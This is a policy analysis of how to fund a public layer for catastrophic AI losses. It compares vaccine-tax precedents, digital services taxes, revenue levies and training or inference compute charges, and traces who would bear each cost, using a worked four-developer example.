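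Before 1997, the vaccine tax varied widely by product. A dose of DPT (diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus) was taxed at $4.56, while DT, the same vaccine without pertussis, was taxed at 6 cents, according to the amendment notes to *26 U.S.C. § 4131*. That gap is consistent with pricing by risk, because the pertussis component was at the centre of the injury lawsuits of the 1980s. Congress then switched to 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. The tax on DPT fell to $2.25, and the tax on DT rose to $1.50, twenty-five times the old rate. The number of diseases is easy to count, but a vaccine's risk does not rise in proportion to it.

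Because the rate is a fixed sum, inflation has reduced its value ever since. The 2026 bill would raise it to $2.20. Even at 75 cents, the tax raised an average of about $200 million a year between 2009 and 2013, according to Vaxopedia's *Vaccine Excise Tax* (2016). The fund held about $4.6 billion in September 2024, according to the Treasury's *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2024). It can build a surplus because it compensates individual injuries, and those claims arrive fairly steadily. Vaccine claims can be paid only from the fund, so claimants would have to wait if it ran out of money. Under the same rule and with the same yearly income, an AI fund would leave most victims of a $40 billion loss waiting for decades.

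### Digital services taxes and the location of a sale

Digital services taxes are the closest in design to an AI revenue levy. Since 2020 Britain has charged 2 percent of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. A company owes the tax only if its group earns more than £500 million a year from these services worldwide and more than £25 million from British users. The group's first £25 million from British users is exempt. France introduced a 3 percent tax in 2019, with thresholds of €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France.

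Both countries look at where the user is, not where the company has its offices or computers. If an AI levy did the same, a developer could not escape it by moving its data centres. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports a warning from the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, that two Senate plans to remove tax breaks from data centres could drive investment overseas. But a multinational customer might still buy access through a foreign subsidiary and use it at home. A levy on domestic sales also has a smaller base, so it needs a higher rate to raise the same amount. If 40 percent of the example industry's sales were abroad, an American levy on domestic sales would need a rate of 0.33 percent to raise $200 million.

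The US government objects that digital services taxes single out American companies, since few others are large enough to owe them. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3 percent tax. Two days later, and one day before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. Britain kept its tax when it reached a trade agreement with the United States that May. A country that made foreign developers help pay for its public layer would risk a similar dispute. It could argue that the money pays for losses within its borders, which is easier to defend than raising general revenue, but the US government might not accept that argument.

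### Sales and danger

Revenue is a practical base for a levy because auditors already check developers' total sales, and the state needs no panel of experts to estimate the chance of a disaster. The base is less certain for companies that sell AI as part of a bundle. For example, an ordinary audit doesn't settle how much of an office suite's price is for AI.

Receipts also grow with the industry. If sales started at $100 billion a year and doubled every year, a 0.2 percent levy would raise $6.2 billion over five years, compared with $1 billion if sales stayed flat. That would be useful if the risk grew as quickly. If it didn't, the legislature could fix the yearly total and let the rate fall.

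Revenue is also a better guide than risk to what a developer can afford. If the state collected $2 billion a year to build the fund faster, D would owe $20 million under a revenue levy, compared with $200 million under risk-based shares.

The main objection is that the levy tracks sales rather than danger. Sales partly indicate danger, because a model with more customers has more opportunities to cause harm. Insurers often use a business's sales to price ordinary liability cover for this reason, but they multiply sales by a rate that depends on the type of business. Sales are least informative about the largest losses, because a developer could cause a catastrophe with a model it was still testing and had never sold.

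The state could set more than one rate, as the insurers do. Suppose officials in the example cannot estimate any developer's risk precisely but agree that A is much safer per dollar of sales than the others. They charge A 0.067 percent and everyone else 0.4 percent. A then pays $40 million, B $120 million, C $36 million and D $4 million. B overpays by $40 million, and C and D still underpay, but the amount charged to the wrong developer falls from $80 million to $40 million.

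## Charges on training compute

A revenue levy collects nothing for a model that its developer is still testing and has never sold. The developer would owe a charge on training compute whether or not anyone ever buys access. The charge is also based on a physical quantity, so the state doesn't have to decide how much of an office suite's price is for AI. A more ambitious argument is that the charge falls most heavily on the most dangerous models, since the models that take the most computing power to train may also be the most capable of causing a catastrophe.

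### What the charge would count

A dense model uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) for every token it processes. The standard estimate of its training compute is

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training software performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Meta's own figure, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) relays.

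Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if N is 37 billion. If a statute mistakenly counted all 671 billion parameters, the charge would be eighteen times as high.

An auditor can check the estimate against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of top speed the chips achieve. If a developer runs 16,000 chips at 40 percent utilisation, and each has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, together they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and would need about 69 days for a run the size of Llama's. Utilisation is the easiest of these numbers to misstate. A developer that reported 30 percent when the actual figure was 40 percent would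 cut its bill by a quarter.

The state could charge for each training run or for a developer's yearly total. At a flat rate, ten runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost the same as one of 10²⁶. If the rate rose with the size of the run, a developer could save money by training in stages and calling each stage a separate run. The state could prevent this by adding up all the compute that went into each model, but it would then bill some operations several times. If a developer used 10²⁶ FLOP to train a base model and another 10²⁵ on each of three products made from it, the three products' totals would add up to 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although the developer performed only 1.3 × 10²⁶. A yearly total counts each operation once, but it includes failed runs and small experiments that endanger nobody.

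A third possible base is effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by an efficiency factor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the idea. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, the factor is three, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP using that method counts as 3 × 10²⁵. Trout's fee for each training run would use this base, and a government agency would estimate the factor.

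### Who could meter it

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them. The simplest check would be cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long. Ansari rates these records as usable now. But each company sees only its own share of a customer's work, so a tax authority would have to combine records from all of them. If a developer trains in its own data centres, as Google does, its records would still be self-reported.

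Billing records also don't show what the chips were doing. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and similar signals has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Electricity meters can reveal a large data centre, but they can't distinguish training from a climate simulation.

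A counter on the chip itself would be more exact. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track operations, but these are debugging tools accessed through firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop governance-grade metering, and another four years to get it into enough chips. Until then, a charge would depend on billing records and audited returns.

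### Thresholds and charges

Several laws use training compute to decide which developers must follow safety rules, but none charges for it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This rule is in force, and the European Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

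The American states of California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, as passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Illinois modelled its law on those of the other two states, and its governor signed it in July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

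At the federal level there are only bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, also has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) toward it. Officials would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. Raising it would spare ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, but better algorithms let developers reach any given dangerous capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. In October, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that another draft bill, with a threshold of 10²⁵, would eventually cover much smaller startups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

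A charge requires more accurate measurement of compute than a threshold does. A 30 percent error in measuring Llama 3.1's training compute would change a charge proportional to compute by 30 percent but would not affect the model's legal status, because its compute is nearly four times the EU's threshold.

Trout's fee charges compute directly, while Friedman's formula for dividing a bill after a loss uses compute as one of its inputs. Most other proposals for a compute tax aim to replace lost income tax or help displaced workers. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht borrows a distinction from Korinek and Lockwood between taxing the chips and data centres a company owns and taxing the computation it performs. A government can collect a tax on chips and data centres without counting operations, but a company owes it even if the chips are idle.

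From December 31, 2026, the Canadian province of Alberta will charge large data centres connected to the grid 2 percent on their computer hardware, Western Standard reports. Operators can deduct the full amount from their provincial corporate income tax, so the charge adds nothing to the total tax bill of a sufficiently profitable company. A loss fund financed this way would take much of its money from the province's general budget.

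### The charge in the example industry

Suppose the four developers together use 10²⁸ FLOP a year for training (an invented figure). A charge of $20,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP would then raise the $200 million that the public layer costs on average.

| Developer | Compute charge | Share of revenue | Revenue levy | Risk-based premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | 0.17% | $120 million | $40 million |
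| B | $60 million | 0.20% | $60 million | $80 million |
| C | $30 million | 0.33% | $18 million | $60 million |
| D | $10 million | 1.00% | $2 million | $20 million |
| Total | $200 million | 0.20% | $200 million | $200 million |

A overpays by $60 million compared with its risk-based premium, and the other three underpay by the same amount in total. The revenue levy charged $80 million to the wrong developer. The compute charge has a smaller error here only because of the invented shares. If C used 5 percent of the industry's training compute instead of 15, and A used 60 percent instead of 50, the compute charge would also charge $80 million to the wrong developer. Nobody has the data to say which base would be closer to risk-based premiums in the real industry.

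The charge would be small compared with the cost of training. If a chip like those described earlier rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million, and the charge adds roughly 1.4 percent to that.

### Does danger rise with compute?

The charge can work as a tax on danger only if danger rises with training compute, the state can set the rate close to the harm that extra compute causes, and developers have no untaxed way to build something equally dangerous.

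There is good evidence that capability rises with compute when other things stay the same. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares the time horizons of models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rises in roughly a straight line with training compute, with about the same slope in both families.

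The relationship is much looser between developers and over time. DeepSeek-V3 scored well above the original GPT-4 on standard benchmarks but was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. At the example's rate, the charge would have been $420,000 for GPT-4 and $66,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released more than two years after GPT-4, took only about three times as much compute.

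Newer evidence comes from OpenAI's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly they predict text they have not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent.

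A compute charge would have risen along with the capability if OpenAI achieved this mainly by using more compute, but would have lagged behind if it mainly found better methods. OpenAI's chart doesn't show which mattered more, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that both contributed: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied the research accumulated in that time and used computing capacity that had been waiting. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

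The period when pretraining loss was flat is a bigger problem for the charge than the period when it fell steeply. Pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from what it did after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, though one of its four measures showed no change. Developers were also letting models compute for longer before answering at that time, so the effect of longer computation is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning.

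Even a perfect measure of capability would not fully capture danger, because two equally capable models can differ greatly in how well their developers guard them and in who can use them. Compute is probably most useful for distinguishing models that are too weak to cause a catastrophe from those that might, which is roughly how the threshold laws use it. It is much less reliable for deciding whether one frontier developer should pay twice as much as another.

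### Setting the rate

Trout describes the indemnity fee as a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax set equal to the harm that one more unit causes. A single rate per FLOP can match that harm only if a unit of compute is about equally harmful whoever uses it. In the example, 10²⁴ FLOP of training creates an expected loss of $8,000 at A, about $27,000 at B, and $40,000 at both C and D. The uniform rate of $20,000 charges A two and a half times what it should pay, and charges C and D half of what they should pay.

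These figures are also averages, whereas a Pigouvian rate should equal the expected harm from each additional unit of compute. Suppose that a model could carry out a disastrous cyberattack only if its training exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP, and that crossing this threshold raised the yearly chance of a $40 billion loss from zero to 0.2 percent. The expected loss would rise only at the threshold, by $80 million a year. A flat rate would charge $20 million for the compute up to 10²⁷ FLOP, which created none of this risk, and almost nothing for the small addition that crossed the threshold. A large fee for crossing it would work better, but nobody knows where the threshold is, and it moves as algorithms improve.

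*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute as a practical, indirect measure because the risk of an AI catastrophe is so hard to assess. Counting operations is more objective than surveying experts, but it only helps divide the total among developers. The $200 million total comes from the same uncertain probabilities as a risk-based premium. The state divides it by the industry's compute to get the rate of $20,000, so if the probabilities are wrong by a factor of fifty, the rate is too.

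### What developers could do instead

Few developers would redesign their training to avoid a charge of 1.4 percent, but the incentive grows with the rate. If the state collected $2 billion a year to build up a fund, the charge would be 14 percent of the cost of training. Even at a low rate, the charge will miss more of the danger if developers move, for unrelated reasons, to methods that rely less on training compute.

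One such method is to let a model compute for longer when it answers. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and pick the best attempt. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more compute at run time. The charge would then fall from $2 million to $20,000. Each answer would cost more, so the method is unattractive for a free chatbot with millions of users, but someone planning an attack may need only a few very good answers and could afford them. Inference, the use of a model after training, already takes about four times as much compute as training, according to a figure cited in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), so a charge on training would apply to only about a fifth of the total.

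Developers can also reduce a compute charge through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability. Suppose one company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and another uses 10²⁴ to train a distilled copy. The first owes $2 million and the second owes $20,000, even if the copy is nearly as dangerous. If the first company trained its model abroad, the state may collect only the $20,000.

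Reinforcement learning is training, so the charge should cover it. During this stage a model typically makes many attempts at each problem, and producing those attempts takes much of the computing. Data-centre metering may not distinguish this work from ordinary use of a finished model, so the law would have to classify it by its purpose, which the developer knows better than anyone else.

A recent debate about limiting pretraining loss shows how developers might respond to a rule that covers only part of their work. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based on this loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, and Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and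 Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit but warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms and could use them all at once if the limit ended. A charge would put much less pressure on developers than a limit, because they could simply pay it. It would still push them toward reinforcement learning and better algorithms, and better algorithms would lower their bill immediately.

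A developer could also train in another country. Squire Patton Boggs' *Will businesses be taxed for using AI?* warns that AI companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes unless governments coordinate. The state could respond by charging for every model sold within its borders, wherever the developer trained it, but it would then depend on foreign billing records. Developers can also spread one run across many sites, but the extra cost would not be worth paying to avoid a 1.4 percent charge.

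### Keeping the base up to date

Under a fixed rate per FLOP, the charge for reaching a given capability falls every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times more efficient each year. A developer that owes $1 million today to reach a certain capability would then owe about $290,000 next year and $82,000 the year after. The Tax Policy Center expects the base of a compute tax to shrink as training becomes more efficient. So far, though, developers have used the savings to train larger models, and frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari's study of hardware. If the industry's total compute grew that fast, the $200 million would become $3.2 billion within two years, regardless of how much the danger had grown.

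Regular adjustment could correct for both trends. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends that a panel of experts revise compute thresholds, and a similar panel could set the efficiency factor for effective compute. The available estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that imply efficiency grows by a factor of roughly three or four each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* addresses a narrower question and estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Over two years, an annual factor of 3 compounds to 9, and an annual factor of 60 compounds to 3,600.

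The state can avoid most of this uncertainty by fixing the total at $200 million and dividing it among developers in proportion to their effective compute. If everyone's algorithms improve equally, the shares stay the same. But if A's methods were twice as efficient as everyone else's, A's share would rise from 50 to 67 percent and its bill from $100 million to $133 million.

Those differences are hard to measure from outside. Most gains in pretraining efficiency over the past decade came from innovations that help larger runs more, according to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run 4 times as efficient. A and D could therefore use the same technique and need different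 factors.

Better data may matter even more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Improved data made training 12 times more efficient, and improved model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, millions of times less than Llama's, so the split may differ at the frontier. If it is similar, the agency would have to inspect developers' closely guarded training data, and every developer would have a reason to make its methods look ordinary.

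### Charging for inference as well

If the charge also covered inference, developers could no longer reduce it by moving work from training to inference. Metering would also be easier because data centres would not have to separate the two, although they would still have to exclude computing unrelated to AI. Cloud companies already record and bill for computing use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible methods for governing inference are supported by commercial technology, but none would be adequate against a highly capable state running its own models.

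However, a drawback of the wider base is that it can produce almost the same bills as the revenue levy. Suppose inference takes four times as much compute as training, and each developer's share of inference compute equals its share of revenue. Most of the base would then depend on how many people use each model. To raise $200 million from training and inference together, the state would charge A $116 million, B $60 million, C $20.4 million and D $3.6 million.

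Another remaining problem is that a tax on FLOP would fall as models became more efficient, even if their output stayed the same. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a company that halves the computing its model needs to write the code for a website, which would also halve the tax on that work. They prefer a tax on tokens for this reason, but they think FLOP may be easier to audit and would consider combining the two.

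The drawback of the wider base is clearest with open-weight models. If D gave its model away, the charge on training alone would still collect $10 million from D. The combined charge would collect only $2 million for the same training, because its rate per FLOP would be a fifth as high. The state would have to collect the rest from whoever ran copies of the model, and it could not meter copies that people ran on their own computers.

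## Who ends up paying

Developers A, B, C and D would owe nearly the same amounts under a charge on training and inference together as under a revenue levy. Who bears the cost depends on whether a developer recovers the money by raising its prices or paying less for chips, or gives its investors a lower return.

### How a charge moves through a market

The simplest case is a market with many competing sellers, where the state charges a fixed sum for each unit sold. The outcome depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers cut output when the amount they keep falls by 1 percent. The price settles where purchases and output have fallen equally, which gives

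buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

The side of the market that responds more to price bears less of the charge. If the charge is $1 on a $100 service, the supply elasticity is 2 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers pay two thirds of the charge, or 67 cents, and buy 0.67 percent less. Sellers receive 33 cents less per unit and, because their elasticity is 2, cut output by the same 0.67 percent.

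*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) preliminarily estimates that the short-run elasticity of demand for language models is just above one. If it is 1.1, buyers bear 82 percent of the charge when developers can add capacity easily (a supply elasticity of 5), but 31 percent when a chip shortage holds the supply elasticity down to 0.5.

The formula fails when there are only a few sellers. A developer with no close competitor might charge $100 for a service that costs it $40 to supply. The example industry's levy of 0.2 percent of revenue would take 20 cents of each sale. Because the developer keeps 99.8 percent of the price, the levy affects its pricing in the same way as a 0.2 percent rise in its costs, or 8 cents. If demand falls along a straight line as the price rises, the developer earns the most by passing on half of those 8 cents, so the customer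 pays 4 cents more and the developer bears the other 16 cents of the levy. If the elasticity of demand is the same at every price, the customer pays the full 20 cents. Both demand curves are consistent with today's price and sales, so a legislature could not tell from those which outcome to expect.

| Conditions | Rise in a $100 bill after a 0.2% levy |
|---|---|
| Many sellers with constant costs | 20 cents |
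| Many sellers, supply elasticity 2, demand elasticity 1 | 13 cents |
| One seller, $40 cost, same elasticity at every price | 20 cents |
| One seller, $40 cost, straight-line demand | 4 cents |
| One seller, no cost of supply | Nothing |
| Fixed capacity, fully used | Nothing |

*Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an IMF working paper (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), reports the "no cost" result from earlier research on digital platforms. The price that brings in the most revenue before the levy also does so after it. The result can fail when platforms compete, and it fits AI poorly because each answer uses electricity and chip time. In the fixed-capacity case, the price is already as high as it can go without leaving chips idle, so the charge comes out of the earnings of whoever owns the scarce capacity.

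Some developers sell below cost to win customers, and their investors may cover the charge as a slightly larger loss. That can last only as long as the investors are willing to wait for a return. A developer may also keep its prices the same and tighten the limits on its free service, in which case users bear part of the charge by getting less for free.

If a developer's bill doesn't depend on its current sales, the cost of serving one more customer stays the same. The most profitable price therefore doesn't change either, and shareholders bear the bill. This assumes that the developer was already charging that price and can pay the bill without cutting back.

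### What happened when governments charged platforms and banks

Digital services taxes provide the closest evidence on a revenue levy. Langenmayr and Muddasani (2025), in *Navigating the Amazon*, studied the fees that Amazon charges other sellers to store, pack and deliver their goods. Between December 2017 and February 2022, the period they examined, France, Italy and Spain introduced taxes of 3 percent and Britain introduced one of 2 percent, while Germany introduced none. On average, fees rose by 0.5 percent for each percentage point of tax. They rose by about the full tax in France and Spain and by more than the tax in Britain, but hardly at all in Italy. The paper's 2026 version reports that Amazon raised its fees by roughly the amount of the tax in most countries.

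Langenmayr and Muddasani tested whether shoppers paid the tax by comparing Amazon's prices for its own sales, which the tax doesn't cover, with other sellers' prices for identical products sold through its warehouses. The other sellers' prices rose by 0.8 to 2.6 percent. In France, Spain and Britain, shoppers paid an extra 1.1 to 2.7 euros or pounds for each euro or pound of tax Amazon owed. Rounding, changes in Amazon's other fees and the sellers' own pricing strategies may explain why prices rose by more than the tax. Book prices provide a check on this result. They rose in Britain but not in France or Spain, where the law restricts price changes on new books.

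Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. An impact assessment of the proposed French tax estimated that consumers would bear about 55 percent of the burden, businesses that use the platforms 40 percent and the large internet companies 5 percent. Google adds surcharges to advertisers' bills in several countries, including 2 percent in Britain and 3 percent in Spain. Hebous and colleagues also found that imports of digital services fell relative to imports of other services after countries adopted these taxes. Such a fall would be expected if users were paying more, but the researchers caution that it doesn't cleanly identify who bore the tax.

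These taxes are ten to fifteen times the rate of the levy in the example. On a $20 monthly subscription, 0.2 percent is 4 cents, and a developer may not change its price for that. If it later rounds the price up to $21 and blames the levy, the extra dollar will be 25 times the 4-cent levy. Businesses that pay by the token are more likely to see an exact surcharge on the invoice, as Google's advertisers do. Competition from open-weight models that owe no levy would limit how much developers could pass on to customers.

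Evidence from banking shows that a single charge can affect customers of the same firm very differently. In 2010 Hungary began charging large banks 0.53 percent of their assets a year and small ones 0.15 percent. *Incidence of Bank Levy and Bank Market Power* (Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk, 2013) compares the two groups before and after the change, using monthly data from March 2008 to September 2012. Relative to small banks, large banks raised interest rates on existing home loans by 1.08 percentage points for those in Hungarian forints and 0.57 points for those in foreign currency. New borrowers and firms with small loans saw no significant increase. Hungarian banks could change the rates on existing household loans without the borrower's consent, and borrowers who wanted to leave had to pay high closing charges.

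The size of the overall effect is less certain. Large banks' yearly margins from interest and fees rose by 0.84 percent of assets relative to small banks, more than twice the 0.38-point difference in the levy. Either the banks used the levy as an occasion to charge more, or something other than the levy contributed to the rise. The study also ran the comparison with cooperative banks included, which made the comparison group larger but less similar to the large banks. The rise was then only about 0.24 points.

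Companies that have built their software around one model and would find it expensive to switch would be in the same position as those Hungarian households. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, but also that there is frequent turnover among the leading models, which suggests that many customers can leave. A developer might therefore keep its advertised price low for new customers and recover the charge from existing ones when they renew their contracts.

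Deposit insurance assessments are the best guide to a charge that rises during a crisis. *The Procyclicality of FDIC Deposit Insurance Premiums* (Hess and Rhee, 2022) examines changes in the FDIC's rates around the 2008–2009 crisis, comparing banks with credit unions, which lend to similar borrowers but pay premiums to a different agency. After premiums rose by 7 basis points, growth in bank lending dropped by 1.6 percent in the next quarter. The drop was 2 percent at banks with less than $100 million in assets and insignificant at those with more than $10 billion. The interest banks paid depositors showed no consistent change.

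Hess and Rhee conclude that the banks didn't pass the cost on to customers. No price rose, but people who would otherwise have received loans were worse off. A developer facing a large bill after an AI disaster might similarly cut free access or delay a new model. The comparison is loose, because lending depends directly on a bank's cost of funds, and the study covers one unusual crisis. But the study does show that looking only at prices can miss part of the burden.

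### Following each charge to the people who bear it

A revenue levy reaches customers most directly, because the developer owes more with every sale. If the developer can't pass the levy on, the share of profit it loses depends on its margin. A levy of 0.2 percent takes 1 percent of the profit of a developer with a 20 percent margin, but 10 percent for one with a 2 percent margin.

A charge on training compute is harder to pass on to customers quickly. The developer owes it before selling anything, and once the model exists, the charge adds nothing to the cost of answering another question. Investors therefore bear most of it at first. In the longer run, developers might train fewer or smaller models, and customers would bear some of the burden through weaker competition and less capable products.

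Chip owners may also bear part of the compute charge. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and the four developers rent all of them, paying about $14 billion a year for training and $56 billion for inference. The $200 million charge makes training 1.4 percent more expensive, so developers want fewer chips, and the owners must lower the rent until every chip is in use again. If developers are equally sensitive to price in training and inference, the rent falls by 0.29 percent. This saves developers $200 million on the full $70 billion, which offsets the charge and leaves the owners bearing all of it.

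| Developer | Compute charge | Saving on chip rent | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $116 million | −$16 million |
| B | $60 million | $60 million | 0 |
| C | $30 million | $20.4 million | $9.6 million |
| D | $10 million | $3.6 million | $6.4 million |
| Total | $200 million | $200 million | 0 |

A owes the most but still gains overall, because it uses so many chips for inference, which gets cheaper and carries no charge. Real chip owners would bear much less of the charge if only one country imposed it, since they could rent to users elsewhere. Over several years, chipmakers would also produce fewer chips, which would push the rent back up. The cloud provider and the chipmaker would split the remaining loss according to their contracts and bargaining power. A developer that owns its chips would bear the owner's loss itself.

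An assessment for a past loss falls first on the shareholders of the surviving developers if the law sets each firm's share using figures from before the loss. Suppose C has failed and the Treasury wants $5.6 billion a year from the others. If the law divides the bill by last year's sales, A can't reduce its share by selling less, and has no new reason to raise prices. If the law instead takes a percentage of each year's sales, the assessment is a revenue levy of about 6.2 percent. If firms passed all of it on, a $100 bill would rise by about $6.60, and with a demand elasticity of 1.1, customers would buy about 7 percent less.

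The Hungarian government calculated its levy on banks' 2009 assets, so later lending should not have changed what a bank owed. But Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk report that banks soon regarded the levy as permanent and expected the government to update the base, which gave them reason to treat the levy as a cost of each new loan. Developers might likewise expect a legislature to revise their shares during a ten-year recovery.

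Legal settlements are lump sums too, and they are an early sign of who pays. According to CSIS, Anthropic was reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements. If a developer fails and its shareholders' money runs out, its lenders bear losses next, and its employees may lose unpaid bonuses as well as their shares.

A surcharge on insurance policies falls on insured businesses, most of which build no AI. GAO's estimates cover the price of insurance but not who bears the cost after that. A restaurant whose competitors all pay similar premiums can probably recover much of the surcharge from diners. That will be harder for a manufacturer that competes with foreign firms, or for a hospital that treats patients at fees set by the government. Their owners would bear the cost, or their workers would get smaller pay rises.

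### The losses that contracts already move

Customers bear part of the cost of AI losses even without a public charge, because developers' contracts limit their liability. OpenAI caps its liability at twelve months' fees, and CSIS describes the terms of Anthropic and other providers as comparable. The cap has an exception for intellectual-property claims, but it applies to deaths, injuries, discrimination, cyberattacks and regulatory penalties. Because only a handful of developers sell frontier models, large companies routinely report accepting terms from them that they would refuse from other suppliers.

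Suppose a company pays $2 million a year for access and a fault in the model costs it $50 million. The developer owes at most $2 million, so the company bears the other $48 million, less whatever its insurance covers. An injured patient or bystander hasn't signed the contract, so they may still be able to sue the developer, but the company that used the model is often easier to identify. CSIS notes that the defendant in *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action over alleged discrimination by hiring software, is the company that deployed the algorithm, not the developer of the model.

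Customers may get a lower price in return for bearing this risk. If the chance of the $50 million loss is 1 percent a year, a developer without the cap would carry an extra $480,000 in expected cost and would probably charge more for access. A large customer can weigh that trade, but CSIS argues that small businesses often lack the bargaining power or expertise to do so and may not survive the loss. CSIS also presents the developers' position that they can't yet price their own exposure, let alone their customers'.

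The caps could also prevent a public layer from paying. Suppose 10,000 businesses each pay $200,000 a year for the same model and each lose $5.5 million when it fails. The total damage is $55 billion, but the developer's contracts limit what it owes them to $2 billion. If the public layer pays only when the developer's legal liability exceeds $15 billion, it will pay nothing, and the customers will bear $53 billion. They may also have already paid for the layer through higher prices. To avoid this, the law would have to override the caps or define covered losses by the harm to victims rather than the developer's liability.

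### What taxpayers and victims still bear

Taxpayers share the cost of any charge that a company can deduct from its taxable income. At the US federal corporate rate of 21 percent, deducting $200 million in charges would reduce profitable developers' taxes by $42 million.

Delays in recovering the money add to the cost for taxpayers. If the Treasury spent $40 billion and recovered the same amount in ten equal yearly payments, the present value of those payments at a 4 percent interest rate would be only $32.4 billion. Taxpayers would bear the other $7.6 billion even though the accounts showed full recovery. TRIA's 40 percent addition would more than cover this, even if collection began three years late.

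The addition wouldn't cover both a large default and a long delay. If the Treasury split its $5.6 billion yearly bill in proportion to training compute and B stopped paying after three years, the Treasury would lose $13.8 billion of the $56 billion it had planned to collect, unless the law made A and D pay B's share.

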